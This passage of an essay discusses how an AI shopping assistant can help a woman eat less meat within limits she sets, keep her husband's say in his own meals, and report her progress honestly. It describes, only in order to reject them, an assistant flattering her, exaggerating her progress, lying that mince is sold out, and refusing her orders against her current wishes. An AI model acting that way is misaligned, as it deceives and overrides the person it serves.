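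If she agrees, the assistant should help only within the limits she sets. She might let it change two dinners a week, except on birthdays, and remind her once if she orders extra sausages. The hard case is when she tells it on a Friday night to forget the plan and order a burger. If the assistant always obeys, it can't help her resist temptation, but if it refuses, it enforces an old wish over her current one. It can avoid this choice by asking her in advance how to treat such requests. If she hasn't set a rule, it should order the burger, but she could decide, for instance, that she can cancel the plan whenever she likes and that canceling takes effect the next day.

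Her aims for herself also don't give the assistant authority over anyone else. If it shops for her husband too, "I want to eat less meat" is a reason to change only her dinners. If she says "We should all eat less meat", she is asking something of him, so he should have a say. The assistant can still help her persuade him or write to a politician about battery cages. Demands on others can be right, and many moral reforms began with them, but the people affected need a chance to respond before an AI acts on those demands.

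Finally, the assistant has to tell her how she is doing. Kazeev and Phan describe flattery and paternalism as two versions of the same fault, since one deceives people to win their approval and the other deceives them for their own good. An assistant would be flattering her if it called her practically a vegetarian because she likes hearing it. It would be paternalistic if it exaggerated her progress to encourage her to continue, or claimed that the shop had run out of mince. Kazeev and Phan would forbid these lies even when they work, but would let the AI choose what to emphasize and when to speak, as a tactful doctor does.

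An honest assistant can still be paternalistic, for example by openly refusing to buy her sausages. The limits she set rule that out. If she planned three meat dinners and had five, the assistant can say so without praise or blame and ask whether she wants to keep the plan, change it or drop it. If she drops the plan, the assistant should go back to buying the mince.
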